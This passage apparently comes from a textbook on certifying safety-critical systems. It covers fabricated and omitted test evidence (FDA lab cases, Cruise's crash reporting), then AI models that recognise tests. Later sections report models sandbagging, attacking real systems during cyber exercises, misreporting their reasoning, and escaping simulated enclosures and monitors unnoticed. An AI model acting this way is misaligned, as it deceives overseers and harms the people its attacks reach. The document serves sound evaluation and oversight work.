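- **Copied data.** The encounters took place with a different detector, and someone changed the name and date on the report.
- **Omission.** Every encounter in the report is genuine, but the applicant left out some that went badly.
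- **Poor work.** The laboratory reported its results honestly, but nobody had synchronised the clocks, so the warning times are wrong.

Omitting evidence requires the least dishonesty, since nobody has to write anything false. Suppose the applicant staged 5,003 encounters and left out three misses because the camera lens had been dirty. The other 5,000 encounters had no misses, which gives an upper bound of 6 misses in 10,000, below the limit of 9.2. Including the three misses raises the bound to about 15.5, above the limit. Lenses get dirty in service too, so the three omitted encounters were probably the most informative in the test, though the applicant may sincerely believe that excluding them was fair.

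Repeating the affected tests can often correct poor work. Fabricated or copied evidence also casts doubt on everything else from the same people, including reports that look fine. A certifier may not know which problem it has found, because carelessness and dishonesty can leave very similar records.

### The device-testing laboratories

Medical device makers must show that their materials do not poison cells or cause allergic reactions, and many hire laboratories to run the tests. In *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, warned that a growing number of these laboratories were supplying data that were fabricated, copied from other applications or otherwise unreliable.

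A few weeks later, FDA inspectors visited a laboratory in Suzhou, China, that trades as SDWH. The agency's warning letter, *Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute dba SDWH* (2024), describes several kinds of fault. In tests of whether a material kills cells, a machine measured six samples at each concentration, but a technician picked five of the results and the final report stated that there had only been five. Samples from several studies shared one plate, and for some studies the director could not tell which reading belonged to which sample. The laboratory had already found duplicated data in some reports. It retrained the people who edited those reports but not the study directors who signed them, and it had not corrected the reports by the time of the inspection.

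Dropping one of six results can change whether a material passes a test. A material generally fails this kind of test if fewer than 70% of the cells survive. If five samples show 74% survival and the sixth shows 44%, the average is 69% and the material fails. Without the sixth sample, it passes at 74%. SDWH's own investigation had not established why the technician chose only five.

In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to SDWH and to Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin. Inspectors had noticed that several of Mid-Link's test animals had gained exactly the same weight, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA then compared Mid-Link's reports. Cell studies done on different dates had identical or nearly identical results. Different groups of guinea pigs, weighed on different dates, had the same set of starting weights. In a study of a surgical stapling product, the bleeding scores and the pigs'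 weight gains were implausible.

Matching weights are strong evidence of fabrication because animals vary so much. Suppose guinea pigs start a test at anything from 300 to 330 grams, every weight in that range is equally likely, and the laboratory records tenths of a gram. Two animals would match about once in 300 comparisons, and five animals in a row about once in 2.4 trillion. An agency that compares a thousand reports with one another makes nearly 500,000 comparisons, but the chance of even one five-animal match would still be about one in five million. Real weights cluster, so the true chance is higher, but still too low to make coincidence a plausible explanation.

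The FDA gave Mid-Link 30 days to explain the data, why nobody at the laboratory had noticed, and how its procedures had allowed this. Mid-Link also had to check its other studies and give a reason to trust anything else it had produced. It promised to investigate and asked for a meeting. The FDA (2025) replied that Mid-Link had not fully answered any of the five points, declined the meeting, and rejected all data from all of its studies until it corrected the problems. SDWH received a similar letter in May 2025, also based on implausible weight gains in guinea pigs, according to MedTech Dive.

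On 12 June 2026, the FDA began rejecting data from a third Chinese laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. In seven of its studies, technicians had implanted material at 560 sites in 84 rabbits and recorded no bleeding, tissue reaction or other abnormality. Handwritten observation sheets had identical pen strokes from week to week, with only the week number and date changed. The laboratory suggested that its guinea pigs had similar weights because they were raised in similar conditions, and also that poor care might be responsible. The FDA (2026) answered that animals vary even in identical conditions, and that poor care would make their weights vary more. Some of the documents the laboratory sent in its defence came from SDWH, whose data the FDA was already rejecting.

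In all three cases the FDA concluded that the laboratory had copied results or had created "falsified or otherwise invalid data". With this wording, the FDA did not have to establish who did what, or why. This is the right standard for deciding whether to use evidence, because a certifier who had to prove fraud before setting a report aside would have to accept many unreliable reports.

### Who bears the loss

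Much of the burden falls on the laboratories' customers. The FDA holds a device maker responsible for every result in its application, including results it bought from a laboratory. If the application depends on rejected data, the FDA will not authorise the device, so the maker has to pay for new tests and wait. Patients may have to wait too, and the agency warns in *Notifications on Data Integrity* that rejections could disrupt existing supply chains.

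An honest customer may be unable to detect fabricated data. The agency expects device makers to notice obviously impossible results, but accepts that they may struggle to recognise data copied from someone else's application. *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* (Lenz, 2025) says that customers cannot recognise copied data because each sees only its own report, and adds that many device firms lack the expertise to check the results themselves.

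There is still a case for leaving the loss with the customer. If the FDA accepted bad data from innocent customers, they would have a reason to choose the cheapest laboratory whether or not it did the tests. A customer can visit the laboratory, ask for the machine's original files and send a few samples elsewhere for comparison. It cannot search other companies' applications for matching weights, but the certifier can. The certifier should therefore run that search when a report arrives and tell the customer what it finds before the customer plans a product launch around the result.

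### What a possible invention does to a pass

A certifier has to decide how much to believe a report before knowing whether it is genuine. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass is 19 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If the certifier initially gave the system a 50% chance of being safe, a pass raises that to 95%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone invented the report, and that invented reports always say "pass". A safe system gets a passing report if the report is invented, or if it is genuine and the system passes. The same goes for an unsafe system, so the ratio becomes

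$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.95}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.955}{0.145} \approx 6.6$$

The same pass now favours safety by only 6.6 to 1, and raises the probability of safety from 50% to about 87%.

Improving the test helps little if passing reports may be fabricated. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of getting a fabricated passing report, a pass can favour safety by at most 10 to 1, even when the test itself passes every safe system and no unsafe ones. In general, if the chance of fabrication is $f$, the limit is $1/f$ to 1. Evidence that favours safety by 1,000 to 1 therefore requires a chance of fabrication below 1 in 1,000, however good the test is.

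Checking reports for fabrication often helps more than improving the test. If checks catch four in five invented reports, the ratio for the original, imperfect test rises from 6.6 to about 13.5, which is higher than a perfect test could reach without checks.

The calculation assumes that fabrication is equally likely for safe and unsafe systems, but an applicant whose system keeps failing has more reason to cheat. If the chance of fabrication is 2% for safe systems and 18% for unsafe ones, the ratio falls to 4.3. Ordering more tests from the same laboratory may not help, because people who fabricate one report may fabricate them all. Two independent laboratories, each with a 10% chance of fabrication, would together give a ratio of about 43, or up to 100 if their tests were perfect.

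The formula also explains why the FDA rejects everything from a laboratory it has caught fabricating data. Suppose a certifier examines ten of a laboratory's reports and finds that three are invented. If the laboratory's other reports are invented at the same rate, a passing report from it is at most about 3.3 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, even if the test itself is flawless.

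### When a laboratory's trials drop out

Suppose the applicant for the aircraft detector submits 5,000 encounters without a miss, 2,000 of them from one laboratory. The upper bound on the miss rate is 6 in 10,000, so the detector meets its limit of 9.2 in 10,000. If the certifier then rejects that laboratory's data, the remaining 3,000 encounters give an upper bound of 10 in 10,000, and the detector no longer meets the limit, although nobody has observed a miss.

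The applicant needs only about 270 more clean encounters. But a detector twice as good as required would still have about a 12% chance of missing at least one aircraft in the replacement test, so the certifier and the applicant should agree in advance what happens if it does. An applicant who wanted enough evidence to withstand losing either of two laboratories' data would need 3,270 clean encounters from each.

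The certifier should still examine the rejected encounters. If the laboratory really flew some of them, the original recordings may show misses. Those count against the detector even though the clean results no longer count in its favour, because a laboratory that depends on the applicant's business has an obvious reason to invent successes and very little reason to invent failures.

### What Cruise left out

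On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

The dragging was the most important part of the crash for judging the taxi's safety, because a careful human driver might also have hit someone who was suddenly thrown in front of the car. The taxi had not detected that a person was under it. It had also wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which led it to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

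By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published. Cruise staff met officials that day and planned to play a video of the whole event instead of describing it. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

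That afternoon, Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, even though the form specifically asked what happened after the crash. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report then or in its follow-up report ten days after the crash.

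California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, waited longer for the full video. A Cruise employee telephoned the commission on 3 October and said the taxi had stopped immediately on impact. The commission asked for video two days later and received the full version on 19 October, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). On 24 October Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The commission called this claim misleading as well.

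That same day the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds that include unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

The fines came later. In June 2024 the utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000. Kachwala and Shepardson (2024) describe the fine as the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days of withholding. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA also required a plan for better reporting and at least two years of closer supervision, and Cruise amended its reports on four other crashes. In November Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. It paid $500,000,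 and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on condition that it cooperated and reformed.

The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, but losing the permit plainly hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives and cut a quarter of its staff, and General Motors paid the injured woman at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. Not all of this followed from the omission, since the crash itself had exposed a dangerous fault.

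Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise admitted intent in connection with the written report. The law firm's most favourable finding was about the oral briefings, so the two accounts do not fully contradict each other. Still, a certifier should be slow to accept a conclusion about motives from an investigator the applicant chose and paid. The firm's factual findings, particularly the number of people who knew, were more useful.

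### Rejection, fines and prosecution

When a laboratory is otherwise sound, an isolated fault justifies rejecting only the affected study. Rejecting all of the laboratory's work also discards any genuine data it produced, but becomes reasonable once the laboratory has shown that it cannot or will not separate the good studies from the bad.

The certifier also has to review certificates it has already issued, because some may rest on bad data. When the FDA sent its 2024 warning letters, it acknowledged that some affected devices might be on the market, and it began to review earlier applications. A certifier can do this quickly only if it has recorded which laboratory supplied each result and how much each decision depended on that result.

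If the applicant itself is responsible, the FDA can apply a harsher measure, its Application Integrity Policy. Under it, the agency can stop the scientific review of a company's pending applications and begin withdrawing approvals it has already given. The FDA publishes a list of companies under the policy. The policy, which also covers medical devices, grew out of a scandal in which eleven generic drug makers falsified data and four FDA employees accepted illegal payments (FDA, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*, 1991).

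To get off the list, a company has to cooperate with the investigation, remove the people involved from any authority over matters the FDA regulates, use outside consultants to find every other wrongful act, and commit to a written plan of correction. It ordinarily cannot just replace the false data in an application, and has to submit a new one. Under such a rule, the applicant for the aircraft detector could replace 2,000 encounters that a laboratory had invented without its knowledge, but would have to submit a new application if it had invented them itself. That distinction is sensible, because cheating would carry little risk if an applicant who was caught only had to supply the evidence it owed in the first place.

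Fines are a weaker deterrent than they appear. Article 99(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower), for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The word "incomplete" would cover an omission like Cruise's. But the provision applies only to information given in reply to a request, so it would not cover a misleading blog post.

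Breaching the Act's main duties for high-risk systems carries a higher maximum fine, €15 million or 3% of turnover. A large company that learns its product breaches those duties faces a fine of up to 3% if it answers an authority's questions honestly. If it lies and the authority finds out, it could face 3% for the breach and another 1% for the lie. On fines alone, lying is cheaper unless the authority catches at least three liars in four. An authority can change this by treating honest companies leniently or by withdrawing dishonest companies' certificates. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, partly avoids the problem by setting the same maximum, 3% or €15 million, for misleading the European Commission as for breaking the underlying rules.

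California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements, including public ones, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a developer whose honest test turns out to be wrong. Large developers face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with up to 1% under Article 99(5) of the EU AI Act.

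The criminal charge against Cruise required proof of intent, and the case took more than a year to resolve. The utilities commission's rule did not require intent, because leaving out an essential fact can mislead an official whatever the reason. A certifier needs rules like the commission's for decisions that cannot wait, such as whether to keep relying on a report, and prosecutors can establish motives later.

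### Checks on the evidence

The certifier should ask for the original raw data files from the instruments. SDWH's quality staff checked its reports against archived transcriptions of the machine's readings. Those transcriptions were incomplete, so the staff had no way to notice the missing sixth result. For the aircraft detector, the certifier could ask for the camera recordings and both aircraft's position logs, then compare them with air traffic control radar. Anyone fabricating evidence would have to make all of these agree, including the radar records, which belong to someone else.

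The applicant can register its tests by giving the certifier a numbered list of planned encounters, and the rules for excluding any of them, before the first flight. If encounter 1,412 is missing from the results, the applicant has to explain why. Registration works well against omission, but it doesn't stop an applicant from inventing a result for every encounter on the list. An applicant could also fly secret rehearsals and register only once it knew which encounters would go well, so the certifier might ask the test range for its full booking records.

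Repeating a few encounters is unlikely to expose a false claim about rare failures. If an aircraft detector misses 1 aircraft in 100, more than ten times its limit, 20 repeats have only an 18% chance of including a miss. A few repeats are much better for checking quantities that can be measured in every encounter. Suppose the applicant reports that the detector first notices an aircraft 20 seconds before a collision on average, with a typical spread of 3 seconds. If the certifier's 20 repeats average 16 seconds, the gap is about six times the typical chance variation in such an average, so either the conditions differed or something is wrong with the report.

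**Duplicate detection.** A certifier that keeps every applicant's data in a searchable form can look for repeated numbers, identical images and photocopied handwriting. It can also look for patterns that are too regular, such as CCIC Huatongwei's mice, which all gained weight at every weighing. The certifier should ask about a match before rejecting an application, because two reports may legitimately share a control group. These searches work best against lazy fraud, since adding a little random variation to copied measurements defeats a search for exact matches.

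**Protected whistleblowers.** Often only insiders know what a report leaves out. If each of the 100 people who knew about the dragging had independently had a 1% chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one did would have been 63%. The real chance may be much lower because colleagues influence one another, and fear of dismissal lowers it further. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those protections do not cover contractors, who may run many of the tests. A certifier could accept a laboratory's data only if everyone who works on the test may contact the certifier directly and knows how to do so.

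Language models make invented data easier to produce and more convincing. The laboratories were caught because somebody reused old guinea pig weights, but a model can write a program that generates thousands of new ones with realistic variation. An honest applicant can also submit false evidence unknowingly if the model drafting its report describes a test that nobody ran or fills a gap in a table with a plausible figure.

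The certifier should be able to trace every number in a report to a logged test and rerun the calculation that produced it. Test equipment can digitally sign each recording when it is made, so that later changes are detectable, but a signature cannot prove that the camera was pointing at a real aircraft. A named person should also confirm that the tests took place and be accountable if they did not. AI can help the certifier compare far more reports than its staff could read. But if the certifier uses the same model that drafted a report, the model may overlook its own mistakes, so a person should still check a sample of reports against the original files.

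## Judging evidence that the system itself may distort

Even an honest, careful test can mislead a certifier if the system behaves differently because someone is testing it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran pollution controls that it turned down on the road. That was fraud, because people had written the software for that purpose. A general-purpose AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone at the company intending or knowing it.

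Established regimes rarely face this problem. A brake works the same way during an inspection as it does on the road, and the aircraft detector gives the same answer to the same image regardless of who is flying. But a language model reads its instructions and other material while working, and during a test these often contain clues that it is being tested, such as an invented company or a task with no solution. The model may then behave differently than it would in use.

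Test awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. It does no harm by itself, since the model may still act as it would have anyway. Deliberate underperformance means intentionally doing worse than the model can, which makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. It does not require test awareness, since a model may also hold back on real work. Models can also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons, both in the reasoning they write as they work and in answers to later questions. These accounts need not be lies, since a model may misjudge its reasons as people sometimes do.

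### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model was not necessarily sure each time, but a certifier cannot assume that such a test shows how it behaves when it does not consider that possibility.

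The figure also depends on how testers look for awareness. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises for AISI. Each exercise had an approved target, and the researchers counted how often a model attacked outsiders instead. The older Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the exercise as an alignment evaluation 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may have suspected this earlier without writing it down.

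A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that suspects only that its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it takes its victims for fictional. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver an attack on outsiders in 32%. Those attacks broke its instructions even inside a simulation, but the 32% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack real people.

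### When a low score is misleading

Suppose a regulator allows the release of any model that completes less than 12% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model capable of completing 16% could pass by deliberately completing only 10%. For a certifier, this is worse than a refusal, because a refusal is obviously missing data, while a low score looks like inability. Goemans and colleagues thought deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of 2024, but a safety case for a newer model needs fresh evidence.

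The certifier can ask for results on the same tasks described in different ways, for instance as safety research and as work to make models more powerful. A lack of skill would lower every score, so a large gap between scores would suggest that the model was holding back under some descriptions. This comparison would miss a model that held back equally under all of them. The certifier can also ask for results after further training on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability that the model was not using.

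### Anthropic's revised account

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it revised that account and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

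The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from that run one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

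Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. If its actions had depended on its stated belief, they should have changed when the belief did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live made the model abandon its original route every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

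The model's answers also varied with the supposed audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when told that operators would not read the reply. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and called the problem biased reasoning. That description fits the evidence, but it remains unclear how closely the model's statements matched any conclusions it had reached internally.

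An inaccurate explanation can mislead a monitor as well as a person. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about half of the model's actions in this incident when it could not read the accompanying reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. Certifiers should therefore examine a model's actions before reading its explanation. Anthropic also conceded that its pre-release audits had not revealed a problem this serious.

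### Two readings of one incident

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of another incident with Mythos 5, this time in AISI's own July tests, where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI first reported the incident in August, its researchers had not yet worked out to what extent the model believed its situation was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both organisations later replayed the worst run with several models.

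Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models did better. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that these models started the attack in 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

Anthropic doubts that test awareness explains the improvement and suggests that better training may have contributed, according to Brinsa and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the training, because they found that the newer models were also much more likely to recognise an alignment evaluation.

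Anthropic has experimental evidence that training matters. In September it compared Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same partly trained model but received more training on respecting limits. Across 12 simulated scenarios, the average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, was about 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. The extra training probably helped, unless it also made the model better at recognising tests. The comparison cannot show how much of the fall from 60% to nearly zero came from training.

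The replays also tested different points in the attack. Anthropic measured how often a model started it. AISI resumed the run when Mythos 5 was about to submit harmful code, and from there Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently went ahead. They did so even in versions of the replay where they said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Of the models in that comparison, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. A certifier who saw only one of the replays could judge Mythos 5.1 very differently depending on which one it was.

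AISI's caution is the better guide for certification, because the applicant has to show that an improvement will carry over to real use, and neither analysis shows that. But it would be wrong to conclude that the newer models are really as dangerous as Mythos 5. The most useful next experiment would keep the model the same and vary only the clues that it is being tested.

### What a thousand clean tests are worth

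Suppose a model completes 1,000 tests without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected it was being tested in 96% of them, as in the test of Mythos 5.2. If only the other 40 tests count, the upper bound is about 7.5%, or 25 times as high.

This is the pessimistic reading. It treats the other 960 tests as worthless, which would be right if suspicion stopped the model from failing at all. Awareness may instead change its behaviour only a little, or not at all. Let $r$ be the model's failure rate when it suspects a test, divided by its failure rate when it does not. As long as both rates are low, the clean record is worth about $40 + 960r$ unrecognised tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate without suspicion is

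$$p \approx \frac{3}{40 + 960r}$$

| Failure rate when the model suspects a test | Equivalent unrecognised tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The same as otherwise | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Half as high | 520 | 0.6% |
| A tenth as high | 136 | 2.2% |
| Zero | 40 | 7.5% |

A model that behaves worse when it treats everything as a simulation would have an $r$ above 1, and its clean record would be stronger evidence than it appeared.

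The applicant cannot measure $r$ from a record without failures and would have to estimate it from milder faults. Suppose the model breaks some minor rule in 8 of the 40 unrecognised tests and 48 of the 960 recognised tests. The rates are 20% and 5%, so $r$ is 0.25 and the upper bound on serious failures is about 1.1%. With only eight faults in the smaller group, chance alone could put that bound anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. The recognised tests may also be cruder, so the rates could differ for reasons unrelated to awareness. The model might also hide serious faults more consistently than minor ones.

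Developers have published more about how common test awareness is than about its effect. When Anthropic examined audit records of Mythos 5.2 with tools that interpret the model's internal activity, 43% of the records scored high enough to suggest that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need that information to estimate $r$.

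The certifier also needs to know how often the model suspects it is being tested during real use. If that were also 96% of the time, the original bound of 0.3% would apply to its overall failure rate, because the model would be equally suspicious in tests and in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models mention being in a simulation during ordinary use.

Bad behaviour deserves more weight than good behaviour in these tests. A model that attacks someone after saying the victim is fictional may be wrong the next time it says so, as Mythos 5 was. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model has said it suspects it is in a simulation.

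### Getting better evidence

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell the tool's records from those of real use. This result dates from April, before the release of Mythos 5.2, so testers would have to repeat the check with each new model. The study lists test awareness and the range of situations it covered among its remaining limitations.

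Realism conflicts with containment. Real internet access makes a test more convincing than any substitute, but AISI's July tests showed that it can be dangerous, and AISI no longer allows it as standard. Simulations avoid the danger but contain flaws that a capable model can notice. Anthropic suspects that models recognized some of its simulations because another language model had written the messages that supposedly came from people.

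Records from real use largely avoid this problem, because there is no test to recognise. They are most useful for common faults, since a catastrophic failure may not appear in them until it happens, and by then the public has already borne the risk. Someone also has to find the relevant records. Anthropic's first search for signs of internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, and used a model to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out.

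Automated monitors also miss failures. In one of AISI's simulations, the monitor had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated enclosure without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Having no alarms in real use is therefore weaker evidence of safety than having no failures.

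Examining a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, could reveal suspicions that it never writes down. This is becoming more important because models need to write out less of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. OpenAI found that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to do so, and says that auditors need methods beyond reading that reasoning.

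Tools for detecting such distortion are still unreliable. Anthropic used one that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's actions referred to a simulation 234 times, and in 44 of those cases the tool's translation indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence. A certifier could ask the applicant to test the tool on models trained to have a known hidden tendency, and to report how often it found the tendency and how often it raised a false alarm. Even if the tool did well, it might still miss a tendency that nobody had planted.

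Tests by outsiders reduce the developer's influence over which tests are run and how the results are interpreted, but they do not stop the model from recognising a test. According to Transformer's summary, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made its tests somewhat useless. Outsiders also need enough access to check the developer's explanation of a model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning but lacked the training records that might have shown why the newer models behaved better.

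Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wider access to investigate the four incidents from its own testing. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks. An investigator with that access can check whether Anthropic overlooked evidence or read it too favourably, but still has to infer the model's reasons from the same written reasoning, using the same imperfect tools, as Anthropic did.

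## Deciding, attaching conditions and withdrawing the certificate

Once the certifier knows which evidence it can believe, it compares that evidence with the acceptance criteria and records its decision. The record lists each criterion, the evidence for it, whether the system passed, and any defeaters that remain open. When the applicant retrains the model or an airplane has an accident, people will need the record to see what the decision depended on.

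### The decision record for the aircraft detector

Suppose, as before, that the certifier has rejected 2,000 of the applicant's 5,000 clean encounters. With some invented radar figures, the record might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence left after integrity checks | Result | Open defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 9.2 encounters in 10,000 | 3,000 encounters without a miss; upper bound 10 in 10,000 | Fail | No tests with the sun low |
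| False warnings in at most 2% of decisions | 10,000 in a million decisions; upper bound about 1.02% | Pass | None |
| At most one dangerous encounter per 100,000 flight hours | 12 in 2 million hours of radar records; upper bound 0.97 per 100,000 | Pass | Traffic may grow |
| The backup fails in at most 10.9% of the encounters that the detector misses | Receiver tests, transponder survey, analysis of shared causes | Pass, by judgement | There may be shared causes that nobody has found |
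| A warning 12 seconds ahead gives the pilot enough time | Simulator trials with distracted crews | Pass, by judgement | A few crews may be much slower |
| The crew relies on the detector only in daylight, outside cloud | Trials of the image monitor | Pass | None |
| No single failure leads to a collision | Design review; a flight report of a glider that both safeguards missed | Fail | Gliders without transponders |
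| At most one collision per billion flight hours | The encounter, miss and backup rates multiply to about 1.06 per billion | Fail | All of the above |

The certifier should label judgements as such, because they are easy to mistake for measurements later. An applicant would need about 30,000 simulator trials without a late reaction to show by testing alone that fewer than 1 crew in 10,000 reacts too late. No applicant is likely to run that many, so the certifier judges the risk from how much time the slowest crews had to spare. Boeing made the same kind of judgement when it assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds.

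The result of 1.06 exceeds the limit of 1 by 6%, and the 10.9% for the backup is far less certain than that. This uncertainty is a reason to keep what margin there is. Relaxing the limit after seeing the results would also, in effect, let the applicant help choose it. The detector gives only half the false warnings it is allowed, but this does not make up for the excess, because fewer false warnings do not prevent any of the collisions that the limit is about.

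A trade within one kind of harm does not break the rule against compensation. For example, if dangerous encounters were half as common as the certifier assumed, the detector could miss twice the proportion of them without causing more collisions. The certifier would still have to derive the new limit from evidence about traffic. In this case the applicant would gain very little, because an encounter rate of 0.97 instead of 1 raises the detector's limit only from 9.2 to about 9.5 in 10,000.

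### Refuse, ask for more, or approve

The certifier can refuse the application, ask for more evidence, approve the system with limits, or approve it as requested. The certifier should refuse when more evidence of the same kind could not help. For example, if the applicant insists on flying in airspace where gliders carry no transponders, the design breaks the rule on single failures however many tests it passes.

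The certifier should ask for more evidence on the miss rate. About 270 further encounters without a miss would bring the total to 3,270 and meet the numerical requirement, provided that the full set is representative. If 3% of encounters involve low sun, as assumed earlier, a representative set of 3,270 needs about 98 of them. The applicant has none so far but can include all 98 in the new tests. Detecting the aircraft in all 98 would also settle the reviewer's worry that the detector misses one in twenty aircraft in low sun, because a detector that poor would have less than a 1% chance of doing so.

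Approval with limits works when a limit removes the problem. Restricting the airplane to airspace where every aircraft must carry a transponder deals with the known glider problem, and excluding dawn and dusk deals with low sun. Neither restriction makes up the 270 encounters the applicant lacks, having 3,000 of the required 3,270. A restriction can help with that shortfall only if it changes what the applicant has to show. If radar records established an upper bound of 0.5 dangerous encounters per 100,000 hours in the permitted airspace, the detector could miss about 18 encounters in 10,000 and still be acceptable, and the existing 3,000 encounters would be enough.

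A condition that limits use is different from a promise to supply evidence later. If the condition is "The applicant will complete the remaining tests within a year," the airplane can carry passengers before anyone has the evidence. A certifier under pressure to avoid a refusal may find such conditions attractive, but should not use them where a failure would be catastrophic.

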